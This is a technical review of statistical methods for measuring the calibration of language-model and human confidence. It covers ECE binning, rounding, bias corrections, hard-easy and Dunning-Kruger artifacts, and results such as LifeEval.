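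Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, show that even ordinary ECE fits a curve to the test data. Computing it is equivalent to fitting the height of a line of slope 1 in each bin, then averaging the distance from these lines to the diagonal. Ten bins therefore have ten free parameters, each of which fits some of the noise. For a calibrated model with 80% accuracy on 500 questions, noise alone produces a root-mean-square gap from the diagonal of about 5.7 percentage points with ten parameters, compared with 2.5 for a logistic curve, which has two.

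Using fewer parameters helps only if the fitted curve can roughly match the shape of the true curve. In experiments by Kängsepp and colleagues, isotonic and logistic curves typically came closer to the true curve than bins did. They also propose choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the curve on part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a different rule, ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This works well if accuracy rises with confidence. If the two are only weakly related, chance drops in accuracy between bins stop the process early and leave only a few wide bins.

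*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) prefers equal-count bins because models rarely state low confidence, which leaves the low equal-width bins almost empty and their accuracies unreliable. This is a good reason to distrust single points on a calibration curve, but it matters less for ECE, which gives small bins little weight. Each bin adds to the ECE expected from chance alone in proportion to the square root of its size, so for a given number of bins, equal counts produce the largest total. If 450 of 500 answers fell into two of ten bins, the ECE expected from chance at an accuracy of 0.8 would be about 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for equal counts.

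*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test for language models, reports ECE with ten equal-width bins and adds kernel-smoothed curves to avoid jumps at the bin edges. These curves still need a bandwidth, which sets how wide a range of predictions each average covers, as bin width does. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) replaces the bins with an estimate based on the ranking of the predictions. In its tests of four classifiers on 50,000 restaurant and business reviews, the accuracy of the binned estimate depended on the number of bins and the classifier, while the ranking estimate was more stable.

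### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Most of this theory assumes that confidence varies continuously, which is true of token probabilities but not of stated confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the replies were multiples of 5, and each model used 15 to 28 different numbers. The three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of a model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of questions, and GPT-5.2 answered 95 on 42%.

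Unlike response error, rounding doesn't flatten the calibration curve, because upward and downward rounding roughly balance at each stated value. If a model rounds its judgments to the nearest multiple of 5%, the judgments behind a stated 85% lie between 82.5% and 87.5% and average about 85%. The exception is the top of the scale, where a stated 100% covers judgments between 97.5% and 100%. If these are evenly spread, a calibrated model will be right 98.75% of the time and look overconfident by 1.25 points. However they are spread, the effect cannot exceed 2.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the questions for which it stated 100%, so rounding to multiples of 5% explains very little of its 21-point gap.

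Round numbers also fall exactly on the edges of equal-width bins. Futami and Fujisawa put an answer with confidence 0.9 in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, while Kängsepp and colleagues put it in the bin from 0.9 to 1. For the two Llama 4 models in Dai and Wang's study, 90 was the most common reply, at 36% and 39% of answers, so the choice of convention determines the bin for more than a third of each model's answers.

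Suppose a model states 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 equally often and is right 88% of the time at each. If 0.90 shares a bin with 0.85, the 3 points of underconfidence at 0.85 offset the 2 points of overconfidence at 0.90, and the ECE is 2.7 points. If 0.90 shares a bin with 0.95, where the model is also overconfident, nothing cancels and the ECE is 4.0 points. Changing the number of bins also moves answers into different bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Dai and Wang found that ECE changed by about 13% between 10 bins and 20.

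Equal-count bins have a worse problem, because they have to split answers with identical confidence. Suppose a calibrated model states 0.95 for all 500 answers. In a single bin, its expected ECE is 0.8 points. Splitting the answers into ten bins of 50 raises the expected ECE to 2.5 points, although the split adds no information about confidence. If tied answers stay in file order and the file is sorted by topic, the bins will also reflect differences between topics. For another of their measures, Meyer and colleagues avoid this dependence on file order by averaging over all orderings of tied answers. Doing the same for ECE would remove the effect of file order but not the extra noise.

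One bin per stated value is usually best for stated confidence. It requires no choice of bin edges, splits no ties and hides no gaps between different values. Rare values add noise, but the amount is modest with 15 to 28 values, most of them rare. The method would not work for token probabilities, because almost every answer would have its own bin.

ECE is hard to compare between a model that uses many confidence values and one that uses few. With 500 questions and 80% accuracy, a calibrated model that always states 0.80 has an expected ECE of 1.4 points. A calibrated model that spreads its answers over ten values can score about 4 points, although its confidence is more informative.

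### Corrections, intervals and a simulation test

Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology for the squared calibration error. It estimates how much chance has added to the squared gap in each bin and subtracts it:

$$\widehat{C}^2=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(s_m-a_m)^2-\frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 36 (72%) right. The squared gap is 0.0064, and the correction for sampling noise subtracts 0.0041. That leaves 0.0023, which corresponds to a gap of 4.8 percentage points instead of 8. For a calibrated model, the corrected values average zero over many samples, so some are negative. With the correction, the number of questions needed for a reasonably accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it. The method suits language models that state only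 a few confidence values, because it was designed for models with a limited set of possible outputs.

No such simple formula exists for ordinary ECE, so Kumar and colleagues simulate new accuracies around the observed ones, calculate how much the extra noise raises ECE on average, and subtract that amount. In their image experiments, the corrected estimate was much closer to the true binned ECE than the uncorrected one. They call the method a heuristic, and for a calibrated model it removes only part of the bias. To remove all of it, the simulated noise would have to double the average gap. But the observed gaps already contain sampling noise, and adding the same amount again multiplies their average size by only √2. In the 500-question example, the simulation would raise ECE from 4.5 to 6.4 points, so the corrected figure would be about 2.6 points, although the true value is zero.

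Another solution is to hold back some of the data. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the stated probabilities on one part of the data and measures how much the correction improves predictions on the held-out part. Noise in the fitted correction can only reduce the expected improvement, so a bad fit makes the estimate too low instead of too high.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, provide an interval for the squared error. They subtract the stated confidence from the result for each answer, then multiply these differences for pairs of different answers in the same bin. Chance errors in two answers are independent, so their product averages zero and only the real gap contributes to the average. The estimate varies much less for a calibrated model than for a miscalibrated one, and the method accounts for both cases.

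Researchers often compute confidence intervals for calibration error with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed answers. In simulations with 100 data points, Sun and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true error far too rarely when it was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggested miscalibration, while the interval from their own method ran from 0 to 8.3%.

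They also tested four small open language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECEs were 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%, but only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. This is unsurprising, since chance alone can produce an ECE of about 13 points with 100 questions spread over 20 bins. The other three models may still be miscalibrated, because 100 questions are too few to detect moderate errors. The 13-point threshold also assumes that confidence values cover the whole scale. If a model uses only a few high values, fewer bins contribute noise, and the threshold is too high.

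A simulation test avoids that assumption. The researcher keeps every stated probability and draws a new right-or-wrong result for each answer, so that an answer stated at 0.8 comes out right with probability 0.8. The researcher calculates ECE with the original bins and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The average is the chance ECE for these stated probabilities. If fewer than 5% of the simulated values are as high as the measured ECE, chance is an unlikely explanation. The miscalibration could still come from response error or wrong marks, since the test only concerns the stated numbers.

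The simulation always counts answers with a stated confidence of 1.00 as correct. To test whether rounding could explain the errors among these answers, the researcher can instead give each one a 0.9875 probability of being correct.

On the 99 trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, with ten equal-count bins, confidence stated with the answer had an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5. A rough calculation from the models' Brier scores suggests that chance would produce an ECE of about 0.02 to 0.05 even if the models were perfectly calibrated, depending on how the uncertain answers were spread over the bins. Neither figure is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, and the difference between them is little evidence of which model is better calibrated. Chance is a much less likely explanation for DeepSeek Flash's 13-point underconfidence in the separate call,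 which is a difference between overall means and more than four times its standard error.

### Comparisons that depend on the bins

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 19 language models with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of labels and returns a probability for each, in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. The tasks included detecting hate speech and classifying political views, with at most 500 items per task. With 15 equal-width bins, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.157 for Jev. With equal-count bins, Sonnet's ECE rose to 0.156 and Jev's barely changed, at 0.154. Sonnet's large lead over Jev disappeared, although Ibrahim and Zaki describe the ordering of the models as stable. Claude Fable 5.1's ECE also rose, from 0.073 to 0.123.

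A likely reason is that the language models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which tends to produce many ties, while Jev returned a calculated probability. But splitting ties at random would probably not add 8 points on its own. Overconfidence and underconfidence may also have cancelled out within Sonnet's equal-width bins, or the order of tied answers in the file may have affected the result. Using one bin per stated value would help tell these explanations apart.

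The ranking of confidence signals can also depend on whether they are compared by ECE or Brier score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than a consensus score based on the models' behaviour. The consensus score's ECE was 0.068 with 10 bins and 0.070 with 15. But the consensus score had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of stated confidence. After recalibration, stated confidence stayed close to the overall success rate, which kept its ECE low.

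Other rankings stay the same when the binning rule changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares a model's published confidences with two corrected versions under five binning rules. Under every rule, the published version had the highest ECE, and temperature scaling, which makes all probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor, had the lowest. When the number of equal-width bins increased from 5 to 20, ECE rose 17% for the published version (0.133 to 0.156) and 38% for temperature scaling (0.065 to 0.090). Chance error would produce this larger relative rise for the better calibrated version.

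*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds that two language models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English, with both 5 and 25 bins. With 10 or more bins, the ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for Llama 3 and between 26.8% and 28.3% for Aya, a multilingual model. These errors are far larger than the choice of bins would normally add or hide.

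## Why overconfidence seems to grow with difficulty

To look for a hard-easy effect, researchers usually sort questions into groups, such as topics or tests, and compare each group's overconfidence score with its accuracy. That score is average confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy enters the comparison twice. If chance lowers a model's accuracy on a topic, the topic looks harder than it is, and the model looks more overconfident than it is.

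### Topics that differ only by luck

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a true probability of 0.8, and always states 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, and no question is harder than any other. An analyst divides the questions into 20 topics of 50 and ranks the topics by accuracy. The share of right answers in a topic has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so on average the ranking looks roughly like this:

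| Topics | Share correct | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lowest | 73% | 80% | +7 points |
| Next five | 78% | 80% | +2 points |
| Next five | 82% | 80% | −2 points |
| Five highest | 87% | 80% | −7 points |

Stated confidence is the same for every topic, so each point of accuracy that a topic gains by luck lowers its overconfidence score by one point. A plot of the score against accuracy is therefore a straight line with a slope of −1. With 5,000 questions per topic, the topics would lie ten times closer together on that line, but its slope would still be −1. A steep slope is little evidence that overconfidence grows with difficulty unless the topics' accuracies differ by more than chance.

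Real topics usually do differ in difficulty. Let *V* be the variance of true accuracy across topics, and *N* the variance that outcome noise adds to each topic's measured accuracy. If a model's mean confidence on every topic equals its true accuracy there, the slope of the overconfidence score on measured accuracy is

$$-\frac{N}{V+N}.$$

With 50 questions per topic, an average accuracy of 80%, and true accuracies that vary across topics with a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope is about −0.23. With 1,000 questions per topic, the slope is only about −0.015, so the artifact almost disappears.

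### Merkle's condition

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the effect must appear. Let *a* be the share correct on a test and *s̄* the mean stated confidence. Across tests,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,\bar s-a)=\operatorname{Cov}(a,\bar s)-\operatorname{Var}(a)=\operatorname{SD}(a)\,\bigl[r\,\operatorname{SD}(\bar s)-\operatorname{SD}(a)\bigr],$$

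where *r* is the correlation between accuracy and mean confidence. A hard-easy effect means that this covariance is negative, which happens exactly when *r* SD(*s̄*) is smaller than SD(*a*). Since *r* cannot exceed 1, it is enough for mean confidence to vary less between tests than accuracy does. Confidence that has nothing to do with the questions always produces the effect, because *r* is then zero. Merkle's example is the occasional student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

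He then applied the condition to good judges. In his model, the underlying judgments are calibrated, response error has variance σ², and every test draws its *n* questions from the same pool. The two variances are then

$$\operatorname{Var}(a)=\frac{E[t(1-t)]+\operatorname{Var}(t)}{n},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Mean confidence varies less than accuracy whenever response error, σ², is smaller than the outcome noise in a single answer, *E*[*t*(1 − *t*)]. The outcome noise is 0.167 if judgments are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and 0.089 for a true-or-false test on which the judge knows that most of the statements are false. Both exceed the estimates of response error in people, which range from 0.015 to 0.03. A judge with no response error also shows the effect, unless the judge is certain of every answer.

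The condition is stricter than necessary. In this model, response error is unrelated to which answers are right, so it does not affect the covariance, which equals −*E*[*t*(1 − *t*)]/*n*. Outcome noise alone produces the hard-easy effect between such tests.

Merkle concludes that the presence of a hard-easy effect cannot distinguish good judges from bad ones or support one theory of confidence over another. The size of the effect can still be informative. If true accuracy varies a lot between topics and each topic has many questions, a calibrated judge would have a slope near zero, so a much steeper slope needs another explanation.

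### Splitting each topic in two

In *Overconfidence*, Klayman and colleagues proposed a way to remove the shared term. The analyst divides each topic's questions into two sets, measures accuracy on one and calculates the overconfidence score from the other. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second. In the example with 20 topics, a topic with low accuracy on its first 25 questions has an expected overconfidence score of zero on the other 25, so the expected slope is zero. The analyst can then swap the two sets and repeat the calculation to make fuller use of the data.

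The split also makes any real effect look smaller, because accuracy on half the questions is a noisier measure of difficulty. Suppose true accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points, as before, and the model really is insensitive enough to difficulty that its overconfidence rises by half a point for each point of true accuracy lost. The correct slope is then −0.50, but with 50 questions per topic, the ordinary analysis gives about −0.62 and the split analysis about −0.31. Dividing the split result by the correlation between the two halves' accuracies, about 0.63, restores −0.50.

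### What remained of the effect in people

Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies in which people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions. Overconfidence fell by 0.53 points for each additional point of accuracy across 35 samples of questions drawn at random from a defined population, and by 0.72 points across 95 other samples.

They then corrected the 17 random samples from their own laboratory, for which they had the raw data. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

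| Analysis | Slope of overconfidence on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | −0.63 ± 0.31 |
| Corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 ± 0.31 |
| Corrected for the shared term by splitting | −0.42 ± 0.27 |
| Both corrections | −0.20 ± 0.27 |

For the first correction, they estimated response error from the calibration curve and calculated that it would cause a slope of −0.22 at the ends of the scale. After both corrections, the line predicted 3 points of overconfidence on questions that people get right half the time and 6 points of underconfidence on questions they always get right. The interval for the remaining slope includes both zero and −0.47. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors in stacked corrections may accumulate. Dilution from the split could also account for part of the drop.

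They also plotted overconfidence against mean confidence instead of accuracy, and found no significant slope in either kind of sample. Mean confidence has one advantage as a grouping variable, which is that it contains much less sampling error than accuracy. But this analysis cannot detect insensitivity to difficulty. If a model's stated confidence is 0.8 on every topic, while its true accuracy ranges from 0.6 to 1 and averages 0.8, all the topics fall at the same point on the confidence axis, where the average overconfidence is zero.

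Juslin and colleagues doubt that even the part of the effect that would recur in every replication should be called an information-processing bias. For example, a tendency to search memory for supporting evidence could explain the effect only if it became a search for contrary evidence once accuracy passed about 75%.

### LifeEval

Another problem with comparing different sets of questions is that they differ in more than difficulty. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 36% of 86 logic puzzles from a law school admission test, with an average confidence of 86%. It answered 93% of 173 reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, correctly, with an average confidence of 79%. Outcome noise has a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second. But GPT-4o was more confident on the harder set, so the kind of question evidently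 mattered too.

Their LifeEval test, in which a model guesses a person's age at death, varies difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. Each question gives the person's sex, an age that the person has already reached and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years within which the guess should fall. For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, the true probability is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,d_i,$$

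where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of surviving to age *i*, given the age already reached, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Both come from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. Difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would achieve. A 20-year margin for a man who has already reached 80 makes an easy question, and a 1-year margin for someone of whom the model knows only the sex makes a very hard one.

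At the 1-year margin, the hardest level, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin, the easiest level, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between these levels, while confidence rose by only 46.

The table gives the results for each of the eleven models, all released in 2024 and 2025. The slope is how much overconfidence rises with each point of difficulty, so a hard-easy effect makes it positive. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not fall at all.

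| Model | Mean true probability | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
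| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

The first five are reasoning models, with an average slope of 0.168, and the other six are chat models, with an average of 0.732. The models differed in their confidence. Their guesses were nearly as good as possible, since the best guesses would have had an average probability of 56.8%.

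The life tables are public, so a model may have learned them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each response drew on specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in 22% of responses overall, about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 50% for GPT-o3. Keeping only responses without such evidence barely changed the average slopes, which were then 0.197 and 0.728. But this left only 35 to 45 questions for each of those three models, and GPT-o3's slope rose to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 provide better evidence that reasoning models are more sensitive, because they almost never showed strong signs of using the tables. Their slopes on the remaining questions were 0.177 and 0.264.

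### Whether noise in the reports can explain LifeEval

The artifact in the 20-topic example cannot occur in LifeEval, because LifeEval has no outcome noise and a question's difficulty does not depend on the model's guess. A poor guess makes a model more overconfident without making the question count as harder.

Michael and colleagues nevertheless attribute the effect to noise. They write that confidence is "a noisy signal of accuracy" and therefore responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. The published figures do not support this explanation if the noise is random error in the stated confidence. Such error flattens a calibration curve, but LifeEval groups answers by difficulty, so errors that average zero cancel within each group and leave the slope unchanged.

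More noise would, however, lower the correlation between confidence and true probability. That correlation averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models, so the chat models' confidence is less informative. But a low correlation does not by itself produce a hard-easy slope when difficulty is on the horizontal axis.

Response errors do not cancel near the ends of the scale, because a report cannot go below 0% or above 100%. This could account for part of the slope. Juslin and colleagues estimated a response error variance of 0.02 in people. If a model had errors of that size, an underlying judgment of 9.6% would produce an average report of about 12%, and a judgment of 92.0% would produce one of about 90%. These shifts would explain about 2 of the 25 points of overconfidence at the hardest level and 2 or 3 of the 11.5 points of underconfidence at the easiest.

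The error would need a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 to raise the average from 9.6% to 34.2% in this way, and more than half of all reports would then be exactly 0 or 1. Error in log-odds also pulls averages toward the middle, but its standard deviation would have to be about 5, enough to turn a judgment of 50% into one of 99%. Michael and colleagues also ran every model except GPT-o3 at temperature 0, at which a model chooses its most probable next token, and this removes most of the variation between runs.

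Most of a slope as large as the chat models' 0.73 must therefore come from underlying judgments that change too little with difficulty. This is an inference from the published averages, and nobody has tested it by repeating the LifeEval questions in different wordings. The ends of the scale could explain all of a slope as small as DeepSeek-R1's 0.053.

### A judge who is unsure of the difficulty

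Insensitive judgments need not be irrational. Moore and Healy consider a person who has just taken a quiz and has only a rough feeling for how it went. Before the quiz, the person expected a score of *m*. The feeling afterwards suggests a score of *y*, but it contains error. The best estimate lies between the two:

$$\hat x=w\,m+(1-w)\,y.$$

If the distributions are normal, the weight *w* is the variance of the error divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the scores the person thought possible. Someone who expected to score 5 out of 10 but now feels they scored 9 might reasonably estimate 7, since an unusually good feeling is probably too good. If the true score is 9, a researcher who knows this sees underestimation. If the true score is 1, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 3, and the researcher sees overestimation.

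Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes: six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, the students estimated their scores before seeing the answers.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The researchers fixed the difficulty of each quiz in advance, and each average covers 492 quizzes, so luck in the scores cannot have produced the pattern. From the hard quizzes to the easy ones, estimates rose by 0.88 points for each point of actual score, so the shrinkage is real but small. Some of the overestimation on the hard quizzes may occur because a person who scores 0 can only err upward.

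This is a better way to understand the idea that noise causes the hard-easy effect in LifeEval. A model's knowledge about the question would be noisy, and the model would allow for that by keeping its confidence near an average. LifeEval states the margin in every question, but a model still has to know how widely ages at death vary. This shrinkage toward the average would be part of the model's underlying judgment, so averaging repeated reports would not remove it.

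A model that shrank its confidence toward the right average would have no overall gap between confidence and accuracy. The reasoning models come close, with a mean confidence of 53.5% and a mean true probability of 54.2%. Their small hard-easy effect is what we would expect from a sensible judge with slightly incomplete knowledge.

The chat models do not fit as well. Their mean confidence was 66.5% and their mean true probability was 52.8%. For Claude Haiku 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ECE equals the overall gap to within rounding. Underconfident bins would make the ECE larger than the overall gap, so these three models are overconfident at practically every level of stated confidence. When the same answers are grouped by difficulty, the overconfidence grows as questions get harder.

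Moore and Healy's account could fit this pattern if the models' confidence shrinks toward an average that is too high, as a person's does when they expected an easier quiz. A model would do this if it had learned its usual level of confidence from easier questions, but the LifeEval data cannot confirm this.

### Confidence on science questions

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with Moore and Healy's participants. It used nine groups of multiple-choice questions, covering physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. In one condition, the model answered ten questions at a time and estimated how many it had got right. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B at high school and expert level.

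| Subject | High school: correct | High school: estimated | Expert: correct | Expert: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.3% | 80.0% | 34.4% | 81.1% |
| Chemistry | 47.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% | 84.4% |
| Biology | 73.5% | 85.5% | 28.6% | 84.3% |

Overconfidence is the model's estimate minus its accuracy, so noise in accuracy could by itself produce a negative slope when overconfidence is plotted against accuracy. Noise explains little of the slope here. A line through these six points has a slope of −0.96, close to the −1 that luck alone would produce, but the groups contain about 100 to 340 questions, and outcome noise accounts for only about 5% of the variance in accuracy between them. A calibrated model with the same spread of accuracies would therefore have a slope of about −0.05. The rest of the slope arises because the model's estimate stayed between 80% and 85% across all six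 groups.

Xu and colleagues also found that this insensitivity depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. In their own method, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer, then answers them in a separate call. They compared this with asking for confidence alongside each answer, using GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of two open-ended trivia sets. When GPT-4o gave its answers and confidence together, it was 74% right and 77% confident on the easier set, and 31% right and 87% confident on the harder one. When it estimated its score without answering, its confidence was 75% on the easier set and 25% on the harder one, where it got 36% right.

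Outcome noise on 100 questions has a standard deviation of under 5 points, far too little to produce these differences. GPT-4o evidently had information about question difficulty that its usual confidence statements did not reflect. But Xu and colleagues note that the separate estimate can cause underconfidence on easy questions.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) measured perceived difficulty directly, using problems from a graduate economics exam. Each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 in a separate call, without solving it. The models recognised the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the others had little relation to how often they succeeded. Random error in the ratings or the success rates would also weaken this relation, so the result is weaker evidence than LifeEval that models are insensitive to difficulty.

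### Dunning-Kruger claims about models

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their performance. Researchers usually look for it by grouping people by their scores and comparing each group's self-assessment with its actual scores. This analysis has the same structure as the hard-easy comparison, with people in place of topics, so the same artifact can arise. Low scorers have on average been unlucky, and a reasonable person with only a vague impression of their result will estimate a score closer to the average than the one they got.

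*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports the pattern in six language models that answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Overconfidence was greater for weaker models and for languages on which the models did badly, often rare ones such as COBOL and Ceylon. The paper compares overconfidence, defined as perceived minus actual performance, with actual performance, so accuracy is again on both axes. This matters little for most languages, because outcome noise is at most 1.6 points with 1,000 questions, but it is up to 5.3 points for Ceylon, which had 90.

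One of the paper's two measures of perceived performance has a more serious problem. The model chooses which of two questions it is more confident of answering, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns many of these choices into a score for each question. The researchers then rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A model that could answer every question would still have to choose between them, so it would average well below 1 and look underconfident. Likewise, a model that could answer none would average above 0 and look overconfident. The paper's suggestion that the strongest models may be underconfident rests on this measure.

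The correlations in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* do not support the claim either. The rank correlation between actual performance and the difference between stated confidence and the rescaled score is +0.775, so the difference tended to be larger where the models performed better. The paper reports the same correlation and the same p-value, about 2 in 100 million, for the 37 languages and for the six models, but with only six models a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.07. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical.

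In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better data on differences between models. They generated 10,000 reasoning questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and asked five models to answer them.

| Model | Share correct | Mean stated confidence | Rise in accuracy per point of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 1.36 |
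| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.94 | 2.57 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.77 |

With 10,000 questions, outcome noise is about half a percentage point, so luck cannot explain why the weakest model was the most overconfident. Four of the five models had nearly the same mean confidence, even though their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so when confidence barely varies, less accurate models are automatically more overconfident, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The overconfidence is real, but explaining it doesn't require weak models to be especially lacking in insight, because GPT-o1's average confidence was no more closely tied to its accuracy than GPT-3.5's.

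Sun, Li and colleagues use the term "Dunning-Kruger" for a different pattern, the one in the last column of the table. When GPT-o1 was completely confident, it was right about 86% of the time, and each 10-point drop in confidence came with a 28-point drop in accuracy, so its overconfidence grew as its confidence fell. This comparison groups answers by confidence, while the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns groups that differ in performance. Researchers use the label so loosely that *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes the same result as an "inverted Dunning-Kruger pattern".

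Response error did not create this result, because it flattens the relation between confidence and accuracy. Without it, GPT-o1's slope would be at least as steep as 2.77. The models' answers were also stable, with fewer than 2% changing in each of five reruns with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A steep slope means that the model's confidence rises and falls with its accuracy, but over far too narrow a range.

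The people in the study, who answered a sample of the same questions, had a slope of about 0.5. They were right 81% of the time when completely confident and 54% when they said it was a coin toss. Random error in their reported confidence would flatten their slope, so some of the difference between people and models may be due to different amounts of noise.

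## How the choice of questions and answers creates overconfidence

A person can look overconfident because of how the test questions were chosen. Suppose someone decides which of two cities is further north by asking which has colder winters. This rule gives the right answer for 80% of all pairs, and the person always states 80% confidence, so they are calibrated on randomly drawn pairs. But a quiz writer may prefer surprising pairs such as Rome and New York, an example from Brenner and colleagues. Rome is further north, although its winters are milder. If the rule fails for 40 of 100 pairs instead of 20, accuracy falls to 60% while confidence stays at 80%. The person then looks overconfident by 20 points, even though there is no random error in their stated confidence or in the results.

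### Selected and representative questions

In 1991, the psychologists Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting proposed that this kind of selection explained the overconfidence in calibration studies. They predicted that people would be calibrated on questions drawn at random from a natural population, however hard the questions were.

Brenner and colleagues replied that this prediction had failed. They cited a study by Griffin and Tversky, who drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which state had the larger population. Average confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%. They also cited a summary of about 25 data sets, all with randomly drawn questions. Overall, average confidence matched average accuracy, but all five sets with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, by an average of 7 points, and all four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, by an average of 5 points.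 Brenner and colleagues concluded that overconfidence depends mainly on how hard the questions are, and said they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces it after accounting for difficulty.

Juslin and colleagues later supplied such evidence from the same review they used to study the hard-easy effect. They called a question set representative if its questions were drawn at random from a population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They called all other sets selected.

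| | 95 selected sets | 35 representative sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 points | +1 point |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 points | 3 points |

Confidence was the same in both groups, and only accuracy differed. Selecting misleading questions would produce this pattern. The true difference may be larger, because some sets in the "selected" group probably resembled random samples.

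The selected questions were also harder, so Juslin and colleagues compared sets with the same accuracy. Among sets where people got about 65% right, overconfidence averaged 10 points in 29 selected sets and 5 points in 12 representative, randomly sampled ones, each plus or minus 2 points. The studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that selection caused the difference, but it is evidence against the claim that only difficulty matters.

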